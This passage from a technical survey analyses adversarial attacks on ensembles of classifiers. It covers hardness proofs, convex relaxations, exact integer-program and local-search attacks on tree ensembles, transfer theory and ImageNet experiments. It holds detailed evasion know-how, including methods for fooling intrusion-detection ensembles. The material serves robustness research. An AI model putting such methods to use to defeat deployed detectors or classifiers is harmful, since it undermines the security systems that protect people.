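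The hard part is choosing which group of classifiers to fool. Once the attacker has chosen a group, each classifier in it adds one linear inequality, and standard software quickly finds the shortest vector that satisfies them all. Suppose three classifiers err when $v_1 \ge 1$, when $v_2 \ge 1$ and when $v_1 + v_2 \le -1$. Any two of these conditions can hold together, at (1, 1), (1, −2) or (−2, 1), but all three cannot, so the attacker has to leave one classifier out. With three classifiers there are only eight possible groups, counting the empty one, but with fifty there are about $10^{15}$.

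### A small number of models

Perdomo and Singer show that the best attack can be computed to any fixed precision in polynomial time when the number of linear classifiers stays constant as the input dimension $d$ grows. With $r$ classifiers and $k$ labels, the exact method solves at most $k^r$ quadratic programs, each in polynomial time, and the multiplicative weights algorithm needs only polynomially many rounds.

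They describe the problem as NP-hard once the number of classifiers is "superconstant", which is too pessimistic. Their hardness proof uses as many classifiers as dimensions. With two labels, $\log_2 d$ classifiers produce at most $d$ regions, so the same method still runs in polynomial time. For a 224 by 224 colour image, that allows 17 classifiers and 131,072 regions.

A low input dimension also keeps the problem manageable. Each linear two-label classifier on a plane divides it with a straight line, and twenty lines cut a plane into at most 211 regions, far fewer than the more than one million possible combinations of twenty yes-or-no answers. In any fixed dimension, the number of regions grows only polynomially with the number of linear classifiers.

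### The reduction from Subset Sum

A problem is *NP-hard* if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. Nobody knows of such an algorithm. People usually prove that a problem is NP-hard with a *reduction*, which rewrites instances of a problem already known to be hard as instances of the new one. Perdomo and Singer start from Subset Sum, which asks whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a target $B$. Their construction has four parts.

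1. The input is the origin of an $n$-dimensional space, and its right label is −1.
2. Classifier $i$ looks only at coordinate $i$, and errs when $v_i$ is positive.
3. The defender picks classifier $i$ with a probability proportional to the $i$-th number in the list.
4. The question is whether some perturbation of length at most 1 produces a weighted error of exactly $B$, scaled in the same way.

The numbers 3, 5, 7 and 10 give probabilities of 0.12, 0.20, 0.28 and 0.40. The perturbation (−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 0.1) fools classifiers 2 and 4, for a weighted error of 0.60, which corresponds to 5 + 10 = 15. No perturbation gives exactly 0.44, because no subset adds up to 11. An algorithm that could always decide whether some perturbation gives exactly a chosen error would solve Subset Sum, so the theorem is correct as stated.

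However, an attacker wants the highest possible error, not a particular value, and the highest is trivial to find in this construction. The perturbation (0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) fools all four classifiers. The same approach works for any list of numbers, because the input lies on every boundary and each classifier has its own coordinate. The proof therefore doesn't show that a best response is hard to compute. Perdomo and Singer also apply the hardness conclusion to cases where no perturbation fools every classifier, but their reduction never produces such a case.

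The argument works if the boundaries are moved away from the input. Let the list contain whole numbers $s_1, \dots, s_n$, let classifier $i$ err when $v_i > \sqrt{s_i}$, and set the $\ell_2$ budget to $\sqrt{B + 1/2}$. Fooling a group takes a length just over the square root of the sum of its numbers, so the attacker can fool exactly those groups whose numbers add up to $B$ or less. For a target of 15, the budget is 3.94 and the best weighted error is 0.60, which is what a subset summing to 15 gives. For a target of 11, the budget is 3.39 and the best weighted error is 0.40, below the 0.44 that a subset summing to 11 would give. Finding the maximum weighted error therefore solves Subset Sum, because it shows whether any subset sums to exactly $B$.

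Even the repaired version relies on unequal weights. If all classifiers had the same weight, the attacker could simply fool those with the nearest boundaries first. Subset Sum is hard only when the numbers have many digits, because for small whole numbers a computer can list every reachable sum.

### Reaching at least a given error

Gnecco Heredia and colleagues prove a stronger result in their 2025 paper on the lattice climber attack. They show that, for equally weighted linear classifiers with two labels and an $\ell_p$ budget with $p > 1$, it is NP-hard to decide whether some perturbation achieves an error of *at least* a given value.

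Their proof starts from the *maximum feasible subsystem* problem, citing Amaldi and Kann (1995) for its hardness. Given $m$ linear inequalities $\theta_i \cdot \delta + b_i \ge 0$, the task is to decide whether some vector $\delta$ satisfies at least a share $\alpha$ of them. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues turn each inequality into a classifier that errs exactly where the inequality holds. They place the input at the origin and choose a budget large enough to reach every region. The share of classifiers that $\delta$ fools then equals the share of inequalities it satisfies. The three classifiers at the start of this section are a small instance, with a best possible share of 2/3.

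The budget is too large to rule out any region, so the difficulty comes from conflicts between the models. It doesn't require visibly large perturbations, because dividing every $b_i$ by 1,000 shrinks all the distances by the same factor and leaves the conflicts unchanged.

An approximate answer can still be easy to find. With a large enough budget, an attacker can pick almost any direction and move far along it, forwards or backwards. Each linear classifier errs at one of the two ends, so one end fools at least half of them. The theorem rules out a fast method that always finds the maximum, unless every NP problem can be solved quickly. It applies to a single best response to fixed weights and does not directly cover the randomised attack at equilibrium.

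### The convex relaxation

Perdomo and Singer avoid choosing a group by using PGD to minimise the weighted sum of the classifiers' reverse hinge losses. For linear classifiers this sum is convex, so PGD does not get trapped in a local minimum. If every classifier's weight vector has length 1, the slope of the sum never exceeds 1. A standard theorem shows that the average of the points PGD visits in $T$ steps is then within $\varepsilon/\sqrt{T}$ of the minimum. If some perturbation within the budget fools every model, the minimum is zero, and PGD can get arbitrarily close to it with enough steps.

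This bound is loose at the settings used in practice. In one digit experiment, Perdomo and Singer used a budget of 2.3 and 40 steps, for which the bound guarantees a precision of only 0.36. Guaranteeing a precision of 0.01 with the same budget would take 52,900 steps.

The theorem also limits the sum of the losses, not the number of models that remain right. If two equally weighted models are both still right by a score of 0.01, the sum is only 0.01, but the attack has fooled neither. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues try to address this by arguing that the averaged reverse hinge loss takes finitely many values, and that the smallest positive value is $1/m$ for $m$ models. The share of models fooled does behave this way, but the reverse hinge loss varies continuously.

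With a safety margin $\gamma$, PGD can fool every model without reaching the exact minimum of the weighted loss. The attacker replaces each model's loss with $\max\{y f_i + \gamma, 0\}$, where $f_i$ is the score of model $i$. The minimum is still zero if some perturbation makes every model wrong by at least $\gamma$. Once PGD brings the weighted sum of these losses below $\gamma$ times the smallest weight, every model is wrong.

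For two-label linear classifiers, one convex program can decide exactly whether a single perturbation fools them all, so the guarantee covers a case that was already easy. The relaxation is more useful as a model for attacking neural networks, where PGD can still be run but the exact method does not apply.

The relaxation can fail completely when no perturbation fools every model. In the earlier two-classifier example with an $\ell_2$ budget of 1, it returns (0.707, 0.707), which fools neither classifier. Both classifiers have the same loss there, so the multiplicative weights update keeps their weights equal, and every later round returns the same perturbation. Both classifiers therefore stay at 100% accuracy, although choosing between (1, 0) and (0, 1) with equal probability would reduce each to 50%.

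More rounds can't solve this problem, because the reverse hinge loss is convex for linear classifiers. Under this loss, the attacker never gains by randomising, even when randomising is essential under the 0-1 loss. For example, in Perdomo and Singer's tests on five linear classifiers that distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s, the relaxed attack left a maximum accuracy of 42%, compared with 34% for a single exact best response and 15% for the exact randomised attack.

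For neural networks they use a bounded version of the loss,

$$\max\left\{\frac{2}{1+e^{-z}} - 1,\ 0\right\},$$

where $z$ is the right label's lead over its best rival. This loss levels off at 1 when a model is confidently right, so it comes closer to counting errors. If both scores in the example are multiplied by 20, it averages 0.73 at (0.707, 0.707) and 0.50 at (1, 0), which is the correct order. But it is no longer convex. PGD starting at the origin with equal weights still follows the diagonal to (0.707, 0.707), because the two models pull equally hard.

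### Tree ensembles

Gradients don't help an attacker against random forests and boosted trees, which are combined ensembles of decision trees. A *decision tree* puts the input through a series of yes-or-no tests, each comparing one feature with a threshold, and ends at a *leaf* that holds a number. A random forest trains many trees on random samples of the data, while boosting adds trees one at a time to correct the errors of the earlier ones. Both add up the numbers from all their trees, and with two labels the sign of the total determines the predicted label. The total changes only when a feature crosses a threshold, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD does not move the input.

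*Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph, 2015) proves that it is NP-complete to decide whether a tree ensemble gives any input a positive score, even with no budget limiting changes to the input. The proof starts from 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to the variables of a logical formula makes all its clauses true. Each clause joins three variables or their negations with "or", and becomes one tree. For a formula with 13 clauses, a tree returns −13 if the input makes its clause false and 1 otherwise. An assignment that satisfies the whole formula therefore scores 13, and any other assignment scores −1 or less.

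The best attack is easier to compute for some restricted models. *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles* (Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh, 2020) cites polynomial-time algorithms for a single tree and for boosted *stumps*, which are trees with one question each. The difficulty also depends on the norm. Under an $\ell_\infty$ budget, the attacker can change every feature by the full amount, so attacking one stump leaves no less budget for stumps that use other features. Under norms that add up the changes, each change reduces the budget left for the others, as in the repaired Subset Sum argument. *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (2024) uses Subset Sum to prove that checking robustness under such norms is NP-hard even for a restricted class of boosted trees. Its algorithms for that class are fast only when the numbers involved are small.

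#### The exact attack as an integer program

Kantchelian and colleagues nevertheless find the smallest perturbation exactly for many models, by writing the problem as a *mixed-integer linear program*. This is an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each question in the trees has a variable that is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", and each leaf has a variable that is 1 if the input reaches it. The constraints do three things:

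- They keep the answers consistent. If a feature is below 1, for instance, it must also be below 2.
- They select exactly one leaf per tree, the one that matches the answers.
- They require the selected leaves to add up to the wrong sign.

The solver then minimises the distance from the original input. It can calculate this distance because the answers determine the interval in which each feature lies.

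The paper's worked example is a single tree with two features. The root tests whether $x_0 < 2$. If so, the tree tests whether $x_0 < 1$ and returns −2 for yes or 1 for no. Otherwise it tests whether $x_1 < 1$ and returns −1 for yes or 2 for no. The input (0, 3) scores −2. Raising $x_0$ to 1 changes the sign at a distance of 1, while raising it to 2 also changes the sign but at a distance of 2. The smallest change that flips the sign is easy to find with one tree, but with hundreds of trees the solver has to search through combinations of test results.

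The same approach would work for a known set of linear classifiers, with one yes-or-no variable per model for whether the attack fools it. It would find an exact best response without listing every region in advance, but would still take exponential time in the worst case.

On images of handwritten 2s and 6s, Kantchelian and colleagues found that boosted trees and random forests were the easiest models to fool under every norm they tried, despite test errors of only 0.25% and 0.20%. They then hardened a boosted model by training it on more than 11 million perturbed images. The solver had not finished searching for the optimal attack on this model after a day on a six-core machine, so they reported the smallest perturbation it found within an hour, which is an upper bound on the true minimum.

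The training images came from a faster approximate attack, which repeatedly changes whichever single feature moves the score furthest in the wrong direction. Training on these images made the model harder to fool when the attack had a limit on the number of changed pixels, but easier to fool when the limit was on the $\ell_1$, $\ell_2$ or $\ell_\infty$ norm of the change.

#### Fast local search and its error

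A search that changes one feature at a time can get stuck, because reaching a particular leaf may require several features to change together. Zhang and colleagues search over leaves instead. An input reaches one leaf in each tree, and this list of leaves determines the ensemble's answer. Their attack starts from an input that the model already gets wrong. At each step, it considers lists that differ from the current one in a single leaf and still give a wrong answer, and moves to the one closest to the original input. It stops when no such move brings it closer.

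These are their average results for boosted trees under the $\ell_\infty$ norm. The last column is the size of the perturbation found by local search divided by the exact minimum.

| Data and training | Exact attack, time per input | Local search, time per input | Size ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, standard | 0.013 s | 0.001 s | 1.06 |
| MNIST digits, standard | 375 s | 0.237 s | 2.07 |
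| MNIST digits, robust | 20 min | 0.234 s | 1.07 |
| Fashion-MNIST clothing, standard | 15 min | 0.370 s | 2.15 |
| HIGGS particle physics, standard | 52 min | 0.036 s | 1.00 |

Local search is close to exact on some models but not on others, and you can't tell which from the running time. On the standard MNIST model, local search found an average perturbation of 0.029, while the exact minimum was 0.014. Someone who tested that model with local search at a budget of 0.02 could easily conclude that an image was safe when a successful attack existed. The four other approximate attacks did worse on this model, with perturbations from 4 to about 70 times the minimum. For random forests under the $\ell_2$ norm, local search matched the exact minimum on MNIST to two decimal places and took 0.057 seconds instead of 4.56.

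#### Reusing work between attacks

Testing a model usually means attacking thousands of inputs. In *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles*, Cascioli, Devos and colleagues (2024) found that successful attacks on the same model tend to change the same few features. In two of their datasets, fewer than 10% of the features changed in more than 5% of the attacks. Their method identifies these features from an initial batch of attacks, holds all the others fixed, and removes the tree branches that the input can no longer reach.

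For a boosted model of MNIST digits, the full, exact search took 20 minutes for 10,000 images, and the reduced search was 6.3 times faster. The reduced search uses only some of the features, so it can miss attacks, and it missed 6.4% on average across all the experiments. A mixed version runs the full search whenever the reduced one fails, so it finds every attack that the full search would. It was 5.5 times faster than the full search on the same MNIST model.

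Twenty minutes for 10,000 images is about 0.12 seconds each, far below the 375 seconds that Zhang and colleagues report for MNIST. Cascioli and colleagues separated digits 0–4 from 5–9, while Zhang and colleagues distinguished all ten digits. The models also differed, so neither time is typical of exact attacks in general. The two papers' results also differ on which kind of ensemble is harder to attack. In Zhang and colleagues' $\ell_2$ tests on MNIST, the exact attack took 32.5 seconds per image for boosted trees and 4.56 for a random forest. Cascioli and colleagues found random forests harder, and on six of their ten datasets the exact attack on the forest reached a six-hour limit before it had tried all 10,000 inputs.

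An evaluator who only needs to know whether an attack exists within a fixed budget does not have to find the smallest one. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) notes that checking for existence is potentially much easier, and that both problems are generally solvable for tree models, unlike exact verification of state-of-the-art neural networks.

Some of the newest exact methods come from research on *counterfactual explanations*, which show a person the smallest change that would have altered a model's decision, such as a loan refusal. The core computation is the same as for an attack, with extra rules to keep the suggested change realistic. *Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles* (Khouna and Emine, 2026) replaces the integer program with constraint programming, which represents each numerical feature directly as a set of intervals between thresholds. *Trustworthy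 Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes a method that builds a geometric index of the model and then answers each query in milliseconds. Building the index is the slow step, but it happens only once per model, so the method suits anyone with many inputs to test.

An exact search can also show that no attack exists, whereas an approximate one can fail even when an attack does exist. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) tested tree ensembles that detect attacks in network traffic. Under a query attack that changes one coordinate at a time, a random forest still detected 99.8% of the malicious traffic and a boosted model 99.3%. This attack could have missed evasions that require changing several coordinates at once, so the researchers also solved Kantchelian and colleagues' integer program. The results confirmed that the models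 were robust within the allowed perturbations but could not show why.

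## Theory of transfer from known models to an unseen one

An attacker with a known set of models can test a perturbation on every target, but in a transfer attack the attacker can test it only on surrogate models and must infer how an unseen model will respond. This is a problem of *generalisation*, and the inference can fail badly even when the attack works on the surrogates. In *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack*, Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built an attack on a group of image networks that included VGG16, Inception-V3 and Visformer. It fooled those three on 89% to 99.9% of images, but fooled a vision transformer outside the group on only 37%.

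### Why fooling every surrogate is not enough

Suppose a perturbation $v$ fools every surrogate at an input $x$. Changing one surrogate's answer at the single point $x+v$ to the right label gives a classifier that agrees with that surrogate on every other input but is not fooled by $v$. Adding surrogates never rules out such a target. Less contrived targets can also resist $v$. In the earlier two-classifier example with a budget of 1.2, the perturbation (0.849, 0.849) fools both classifiers but has no effect on a model that depends only on a third coordinate.

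The attacker therefore needs an assumption that relates the target to the surrogates. With two labels, one simple assumption is that the target's score is a weighted average of the surrogates' scores, with no negative weights. A perturbation that fools every surrogate then fools the target too, because an average of numbers with the wrong sign also has the wrong sign.

Bose, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Example Games*, assume instead that the attacker knows a class $\mathcal{F}$ containing the target, such as all networks of one design. A generator $g$ produces perturbed inputs while a classifier from $\mathcal{F}$ learns to label them correctly:

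$$\max_{g}\ \min_{f \in \mathcal{F}}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f(g(x,y,z)), y)\big],$$

where $z$ is random noise. A generator that solves this problem causes at least the resulting expected loss on every member of $\mathcal{F}$, including the target. The guarantee weakens as the class grows. If $\mathcal{F}$ contains every possible function, and inputs with different labels stay distinguishable after the attack, some member labels them all correctly and the guaranteed loss is zero. Bose and colleagues also prove that the order of moves does not matter, but only for a convex class. Linear classifiers on fixed features form one, while neural networks of a fixed design generally do not.

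### Similar gradients and smooth models

*TRS* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2021) bounds the chance of transfer from a surrogate $F$ to a target $G$ using two properties. *Gradient similarity* is the cosine of the angle between the two models' loss gradients, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Its lowest and highest values over all inputs and labels are $\underline{S}$ and $\overline{S}$. A model is *β-smooth* if moving the input by a distance $d$ changes its loss gradient by at most $\beta d$.

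Their main theorems cover attacks that aim for a chosen wrong label $y_t$ within an $\ell_2$ budget $\varepsilon$. An attack transfers if both models label the original input correctly and both answer $y_t$ afterwards. The lower bound is

$$\Pr(\text{transfer}) \ge (1-\alpha) - (\eta_F + \eta_G) - \frac{\varepsilon(1+\alpha) + c_F(1-\alpha)}{c_G + \varepsilon} - \frac{\varepsilon(1-\alpha)}{c_G+\varepsilon}\sqrt{2 - 2\underline{S}}.$$

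Here $\alpha$ is the attack's failure rate on the surrogate, and $\eta_F$ and $\eta_G$ are the models' error rates on clean data. $-c_F$ is the least distance that a successful attack moves down the surrogate's loss gradient, and $-c_G$ is a distance that always suffices on the target. The chance of transfer is at least the success rate on the surrogate minus the clean error rates, a penalty for too little movement, and a penalty for gradients that point in different directions. Less smoothness reduces the distance guaranteed on the surrogate and increases the distance needed on the target.

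Suppose the attack always works on the surrogate, both models classify all clean inputs correctly, every attack pushes at least $0.9\varepsilon$, and a push of $0.3\varepsilon$ is enough to succeed on the target. The bound then guarantees transfer on 86% of inputs for a cosine of 1, 41% for 0.95 and 22% for 0.9, but gives no guarantee for 0.8.

The bound also guarantees nothing when $F$ and $G$ are the same model, although every successful attack then transfers. In that case the guaranteed push cannot exceed the sufficient push, so the right-hand side is never above zero. The theorem is useful only for attacks that go well past the surrogate's boundary, which is common at large budgets. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) used a budget of 5 and found that the boundary of one digit classifier lay 1.64 away on average in the direction of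 attack, with another network's boundary only 0.32 from the first.

Yang and colleagues' upper bound is

$$\Pr(\text{transfer}) \le \frac{\xi_F + \xi_G}{\ell_{\min} - \varepsilon B\Big(1 + \sqrt{(1+\overline{S})/2}\Big) - \beta\varepsilon^2},$$

where $\xi_F$ and $\xi_G$ are the average losses on clean data, $\ell_{\min}$ is the smallest loss that either model gives $y_t$ before the attack, and $B$ is the largest gradient length. The bound applies only if the denominator is positive. With $\xi_F + \xi_G = 0.1$, $\ell_{\min} = 4$, $\varepsilon B = 1.8$ and $\beta\varepsilon^2 = 0.2$, it allows transfer on 50% of inputs for identical gradients and 14% for gradients at right angles. If the models are less smooth, so that $\beta\varepsilon^2 = 0.9$, the limit for right-angled gradients rises above 100% and rules nothing out.

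Attacks can transfer between two models even when the models' gradients are at right angles. Their decision boundaries can be jagged and run side by side, with one stepping sideways wherever the other steps up. The gradients then differ almost everywhere, but nearly every attack crosses both boundaries. In smooth models, the gradient at one point is a better guide to the boundary further away.

### An exact result for linear models

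For linear classifiers there is an exact formula. Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, study the *Rashomon set*, which contains all models whose training objective is within a small tolerance of the best. An attacker with an $\ell_2$ budget $\varepsilon$ targets the best model, with weights $\hat{w}$, and moves each input straight towards its boundary. For another model $w$, the margin in favour of the right label becomes

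$$y\, w \cdot x' = y\, w \cdot x - \varepsilon \|w\|_2 \cos(w, \hat{w}).$$

Their theorem substitutes this margin into any loss that falls as the margin grows. Dividing the margin by $\|w\|_2$ shows that the attack transfers if $\varepsilon \cos(w, \hat{w})$ exceeds the input's distance from the second model's boundary. If that distance is 1 and $\varepsilon = 1.5$, an attack transfers to a model at 45 degrees, where $\varepsilon \cos(w, \hat{w})$ is 1.06, but not to one at 60 degrees, where it is 0.75. At 90 degrees the attack has no effect on the second model, which is why (1, 0) fooled only one classifier in the two-classifier example. Beyond 90 degrees it increases the second model's confidence in the right answer.

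For other kinds of model, Hsu and colleagues give a weaker but very general limit. The error rates of two models on the same attacked inputs differ by at most the share of those inputs on which the models disagree. If an attack makes one model wrong 90% of the time and a second model disagrees with it on 10% of the attacked inputs, the second model is wrong at least 80% of the time. Disagreement on clean data can't be used instead, because models that agree on clean data may disagree under attack, and vice versa.

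### What the data can guarantee

Some theorems derive transfer from the data instead of from the similarity of two models. Tramèr and colleagues shift each input towards the average of the other class, which requires no model. They prove that this shift fools a model with non-zero probability if the model's internal features preserve the direction between the class averages well enough. On handwritten 3s and 7s, the shift cut a linear model's accuracy from 98.2% to 39% and a convolutional network's from 99.9% to 76%, although the convolutional network did not meet the theorem's condition.

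They also disprove the general claim that two accurate but fragile models must share their weaknesses. They added two coloured pixels to each digit, with opposite signs in a 3 and the same sign in a 7. A linear model cannot use this pattern, but a quadratic model can, and the quadratic model came to rely on it. Ordinary gradient attacks fooled the linear model and flipping the signs of the two pixels fooled the quadratic one, but neither attack transferred. Combining the two changes fooled both models, so an attacker who knew both could succeed where an attacker who knew only one would fail.

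*Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* proves a stronger result for idealised data. *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (2018) assumes that a smooth generator turns normally distributed noise into images. If two classifiers disagree on at most a share $\delta$ of these images, and no class is too large, then the share of images with a perturbation that changes both models' answers is at least

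$$1 - \sqrt{\pi/2}\; e^{-\omega^{-1}(\varepsilon)^2/2} - 2\delta.$$

$\omega^{-1}(\varepsilon)$ is how far the noise can move without changing the image by more than $\varepsilon$. If this distance is 3 and $\delta$ is 1%, the bound is 96.6%. But the theorem proves only that a shared perturbation exists. An attacker with one classifier may find a different perturbation that works only on that one, as happened with the coloured pixels.

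### Transfer as generalisation over models

Yao and colleagues treat the models themselves as a random sample. They assume that training draws a model's parameters $\theta$ from a distribution $\mathcal{P}$, and that the target is another draw from it. For a perturbed input $x$, the expected loss on a new model and the average loss on $N$ surrogates are

$$L_P(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim \mathcal{P}}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x), y)\big], \qquad L_E(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell(f_{\theta_i}(x), y).$$

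The attacker wants to maximise $L_P$ but can compute only $L_E$. If $x^*$ is the input within the budget that maximises $L_P$, the *transferability error* is

$$TE(x) = L_P(x^*) - L_P(x) \le 2 \sup_x |L_P(x) - L_E(x)|.$$

The inequality holds for an attack that fully maximises $L_E$. It mirrors the usual theory of learning, except that the models are the sample and the attacker fits an input to them.

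If the loss counts errors, and the best perturbation fools 60% of possible models while the attacker's fools 45%, the transferability error is 0.15. Because the error measures only the shortfall from the best perturbation, an attack that fools 5% of models has an error of zero if the best perturbation also fools only 5%. The measure averages over possible targets, whereas success against a known set depends on the member that is hardest to fool.

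#### Vulnerability and diversity

For squared error, Yao and colleagues split the expected loss into two parts:

$$L_P(x) = \underbrace{(\bar{f}(x) - y)^2}_{\text{vulnerability}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_\theta(f_\theta(x))}_{\text{diversity}},$$

where $\bar{f}$ is the average prediction. Subtracting both parts from $L_P(x^*)$ gives the transferability error. They conclude that attackers should choose surrogates that are both strong and diverse, and note that the two aims conflict.

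The equation alone does not support that advice. Suppose each model outputs only +1 or −1, and a perturbation fools a share $p$ of them. Vulnerability is then $4p^2$, diversity is $4p(1-p)$, and their sum is $4p$. Diversity is highest when the perturbation fools half the models and falls to zero when it fools them all. Diversity is also a variance over every model that $\mathcal{P}$ can produce, so the attacker can't raise it for a given perturbation by picking different surrogates. In Yao and colleagues' tests of attacks over successive steps, the variance was about a tenth of the loss, so vulnerability mattered far more.

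#### The number, complexity and independence of surrogates

Their bound on transferability error gives a better argument for diverse surrogates. With one free constant set to 2, it states that with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$TE(x) \le 4\mathcal{R}_N + \sqrt{\frac{36M^2}{N} \ln \frac{4\sqrt{2H}}{\delta}},$$

where $M$ is the largest possible loss. The *Rademacher complexity* $\mathcal{R}_N$ measures how easily one input can produce a high loss on a random selection of surrogates and a low loss on the rest. An attacker with that much freedom can overfit to the surrogates. For fully connected networks with $l$ layers and inputs of length at most $r$,

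$$\mathcal{R}_N \le \frac{(\sqrt{2l \ln 2} + 1)\, r\, T}{\sqrt{N}},$$

where $T$ multiplies together the largest weight norm in each layer. The bound therefore falls with more surrogates and with smaller weights.

The bound is far too loose to predict a success rate. For independent surrogates, losses between 0 and 1, and 95% confidence, the square-root term alone stays above 1 until the attacker has 171 surrogates. Yao and colleagues used at most 18 in one attack. With three layers of norm 5 and inputs of length 10, the complexity term falls to 1 only at about 230 million surrogates. Simpler surrogates are also not always better. When Yao and colleagues limited the weight norms, average accuracy under attack was 92% at the tightest limit, 78% at a moderate one and 80% at the loosest.

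$H$ measures dependence between surrogates. It equals 1 if they are independent draws from $\mathcal{P}$ and grows as they become more dependent. The theorem still holds for dependent surrogates, but its bound is looser. If all $N$ surrogates are copies of one network, $H$ grows so quickly with $N$ that the square-root term does not shrink towards zero.

Whether real surrogates are independent draws from $\mathcal{P}$ depends on what $\mathcal{P}$ covers. If it covers only the networks that one procedure can produce from one fixed training set, separate random seeds give independent draws. If the target may have different training data, the surrogates are dependent because they share a training set. Fine-tuning them all from the same pretrained network has a similar effect. Yao and colleagues argue that real surrogates are not independent, because the same examples are easy or hard for models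 trained for similar tasks. Independent draws from one distribution would show that pattern too, so it does not prove dependence.

The assumption about the target is harder to satisfy. Yao and colleagues extend the theorem by assuming that the surrogates and the target are drawn from the same distribution over all models with low error. But an attacker who downloads a few popular networks has not sampled them at random from that distribution. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025), which links transfer to how little the loss varies around the perturbed input, includes a term for the largest gap between the surrogate's and the target's losses near that input. The attacker cannot calculate this gap without the target.

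### Why attackers and defenders both want diversity

Attackers want diverse surrogates so that a perturbation that fools them all exploits a weakness they share, while defenders want diverse models so that the models have less weakness in common. Hsu and colleagues describe their result as the "dual side" of Yao and colleagues' claim, and a linear example shows how both can be true.

In a simple example, every model has a weight vector of length 1, with a part of size $a$ along a direction that all models share and a part of size $b$ along a coordinate that no other model uses. The cosine between any two models is then $a^2$. A model errs when the perturbation's component along its weight vector exceeds 0.35, and the perturbation's $\ell_2$ norm can be at most 1. The best single perturbation against $N$ known models follows the sum of their weight vectors. Its component is $\sqrt{a^2 + b^2/N}$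 along each known model's weight vector and $a^2/\sqrt{a^2 + b^2/N}$ along an unseen model's.

| Cosine between different models | Surrogates | Push on each surrogate | Push on the unseen model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | One | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 0.25 | Four copies of one | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 0.25 | Four different | 0.66 | 0.38 |
| 0.04 | Four different | 0.53 | 0.08 |

Using four different surrogates makes the attack weaker on each surrogate but strong enough to fool the unseen model, because less of the budget goes into any one model's private coordinate. Using copies of the same surrogate doesn't have this benefit. If a defender reduces the cosine to 0.04, the four-surrogate attack fails, and even an unlimited number of surrogates would push the unseen model by only 0.2.

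This also explains an apparent disagreement among attack designers. Yao and colleagues point out that some seek more varied surrogates while others reduce the variance of the surrogates' gradients. An attacker can do both by choosing varied models and then favouring the direction their gradients share.

Diversity protects much less against an attacker who knows the whole set. With a cosine of 0.04, an attacker who adds the target to the four surrogates can push all five models by 0.48, which fools them all. Even if nine models share nothing, so that no single perturbation fools them all, the attacker can leave out one model at random and fool the other eight. Each model is then wrong eight times in nine, even though an attack on the other eight would never transfer to it.

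## Experiments in which the attacker knows every model

The theory predicts that an attacker who knows every model in a set should not simply average the models' scores, and should sometimes choose at random between several perturbations. Experiments on small sets of image classifiers support both predictions, although the approximate methods needed for neural networks can fall well short of the best attack.

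### Five linear models and five ImageNet networks

Perdomo and Singer began with linear classifiers, for which they could compute best responses exactly. They trained five models to tell handwritten 0s, 1s and 2s apart. To make the models differ, they gave each one a random 25% of the pixels, so any two models had, on average, only a quarter of their pixels in common. All five still scored above 97% on clean test images. Perdomo and Singer limited each perturbation to an $\ell_2$ norm of 1.3 and tested the attacks on 100 images that every model labelled correctly.

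Perdomo and Singer chose a budget between the smallest and largest distances from an image to the models' decision boundaries. A budget above the largest distance does not guarantee that some perturbation fools every model, although they state that it does. In the earlier two-classifier example, both boundaries are 0.8 away, but no perturbation of length 1 fools both classifiers.

Their other test used five pretrained ImageNet networks: ResNet-18, ResNet-50, VGG-13, VGG-19 and DenseNet-161. The $\ell_2$ budget was 0.8, and the 100 images were again ones that all five models got right. They compared these attacks:

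- **Best single-model attack:** make a perturbation for each model separately, and keep the one that does the most harm across the set.
- **Averaged ensemble:** average the models' scores and attack the result as one model.
- **One best response:** use the best response to equal weights.
- **Multiplicative weights:** run the algorithm for 30 rounds.

For the linear models, they computed the single best response exactly and ran multiplicative weights with both exact and approximate responses. For the networks, they had to approximate every best response with 40 steps of PGD on the bounded reverse hinge loss.

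| Attack | Linear models, mean accuracy | Linear models, maximum | ImageNet networks, mean accuracy | ImageNet networks, maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single-model attack | 80% | 100% | 70.2% | 99% |
| Averaged ensemble | 31.4% | 55% | 26.2% | 55% |
| One best response | 12% | 30% | 16.2% | 36% |
| Multiplicative weights, PGD | 34.6% | 52% | 15.1% | 24.2% |
| Multiplicative weights, exact | 13.4% | 16.8% | not possible | not possible |

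The single-model attack on the linear classifiers typically fooled only one of the five models. A larger budget hardly helped, and maximum accuracy was still 99% with a perturbation of length 40. The exact randomised attack lowered maximum accuracy to 16.8% with a budget of 1.3. To get close to that, the averaged-ensemble attack needed a budget of 2.1 and the single best response needed 1.57.

The ImageNet networks differed less by design, but the single-model attack did almost as badly on them, fooling all five on only 1 of the 100 images. Attacking the averaged ensemble fooled all five on 45 images, and one best response fooled all five on 64.

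The improvement from 55% to 36% doesn't isolate the benefit of averaging losses instead of scores, because the two attacks also differed in optimiser and number of steps. The ensemble attack used the momentum iterative method, which carries part of each earlier step into the next. Its default was 5 steps, though Perdomo and Singer also tried neighbouring settings. The best response used 40 steps.

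The further drop to 24.2% is better evidence for randomising, because every round used the same 40-step attack. But 30 rounds on five networks take 6,000 gradient computations per image, compared with 200 for one best response. Perdomo and Singer do not report what a single best response could achieve with as much computation, for example through random restarts.

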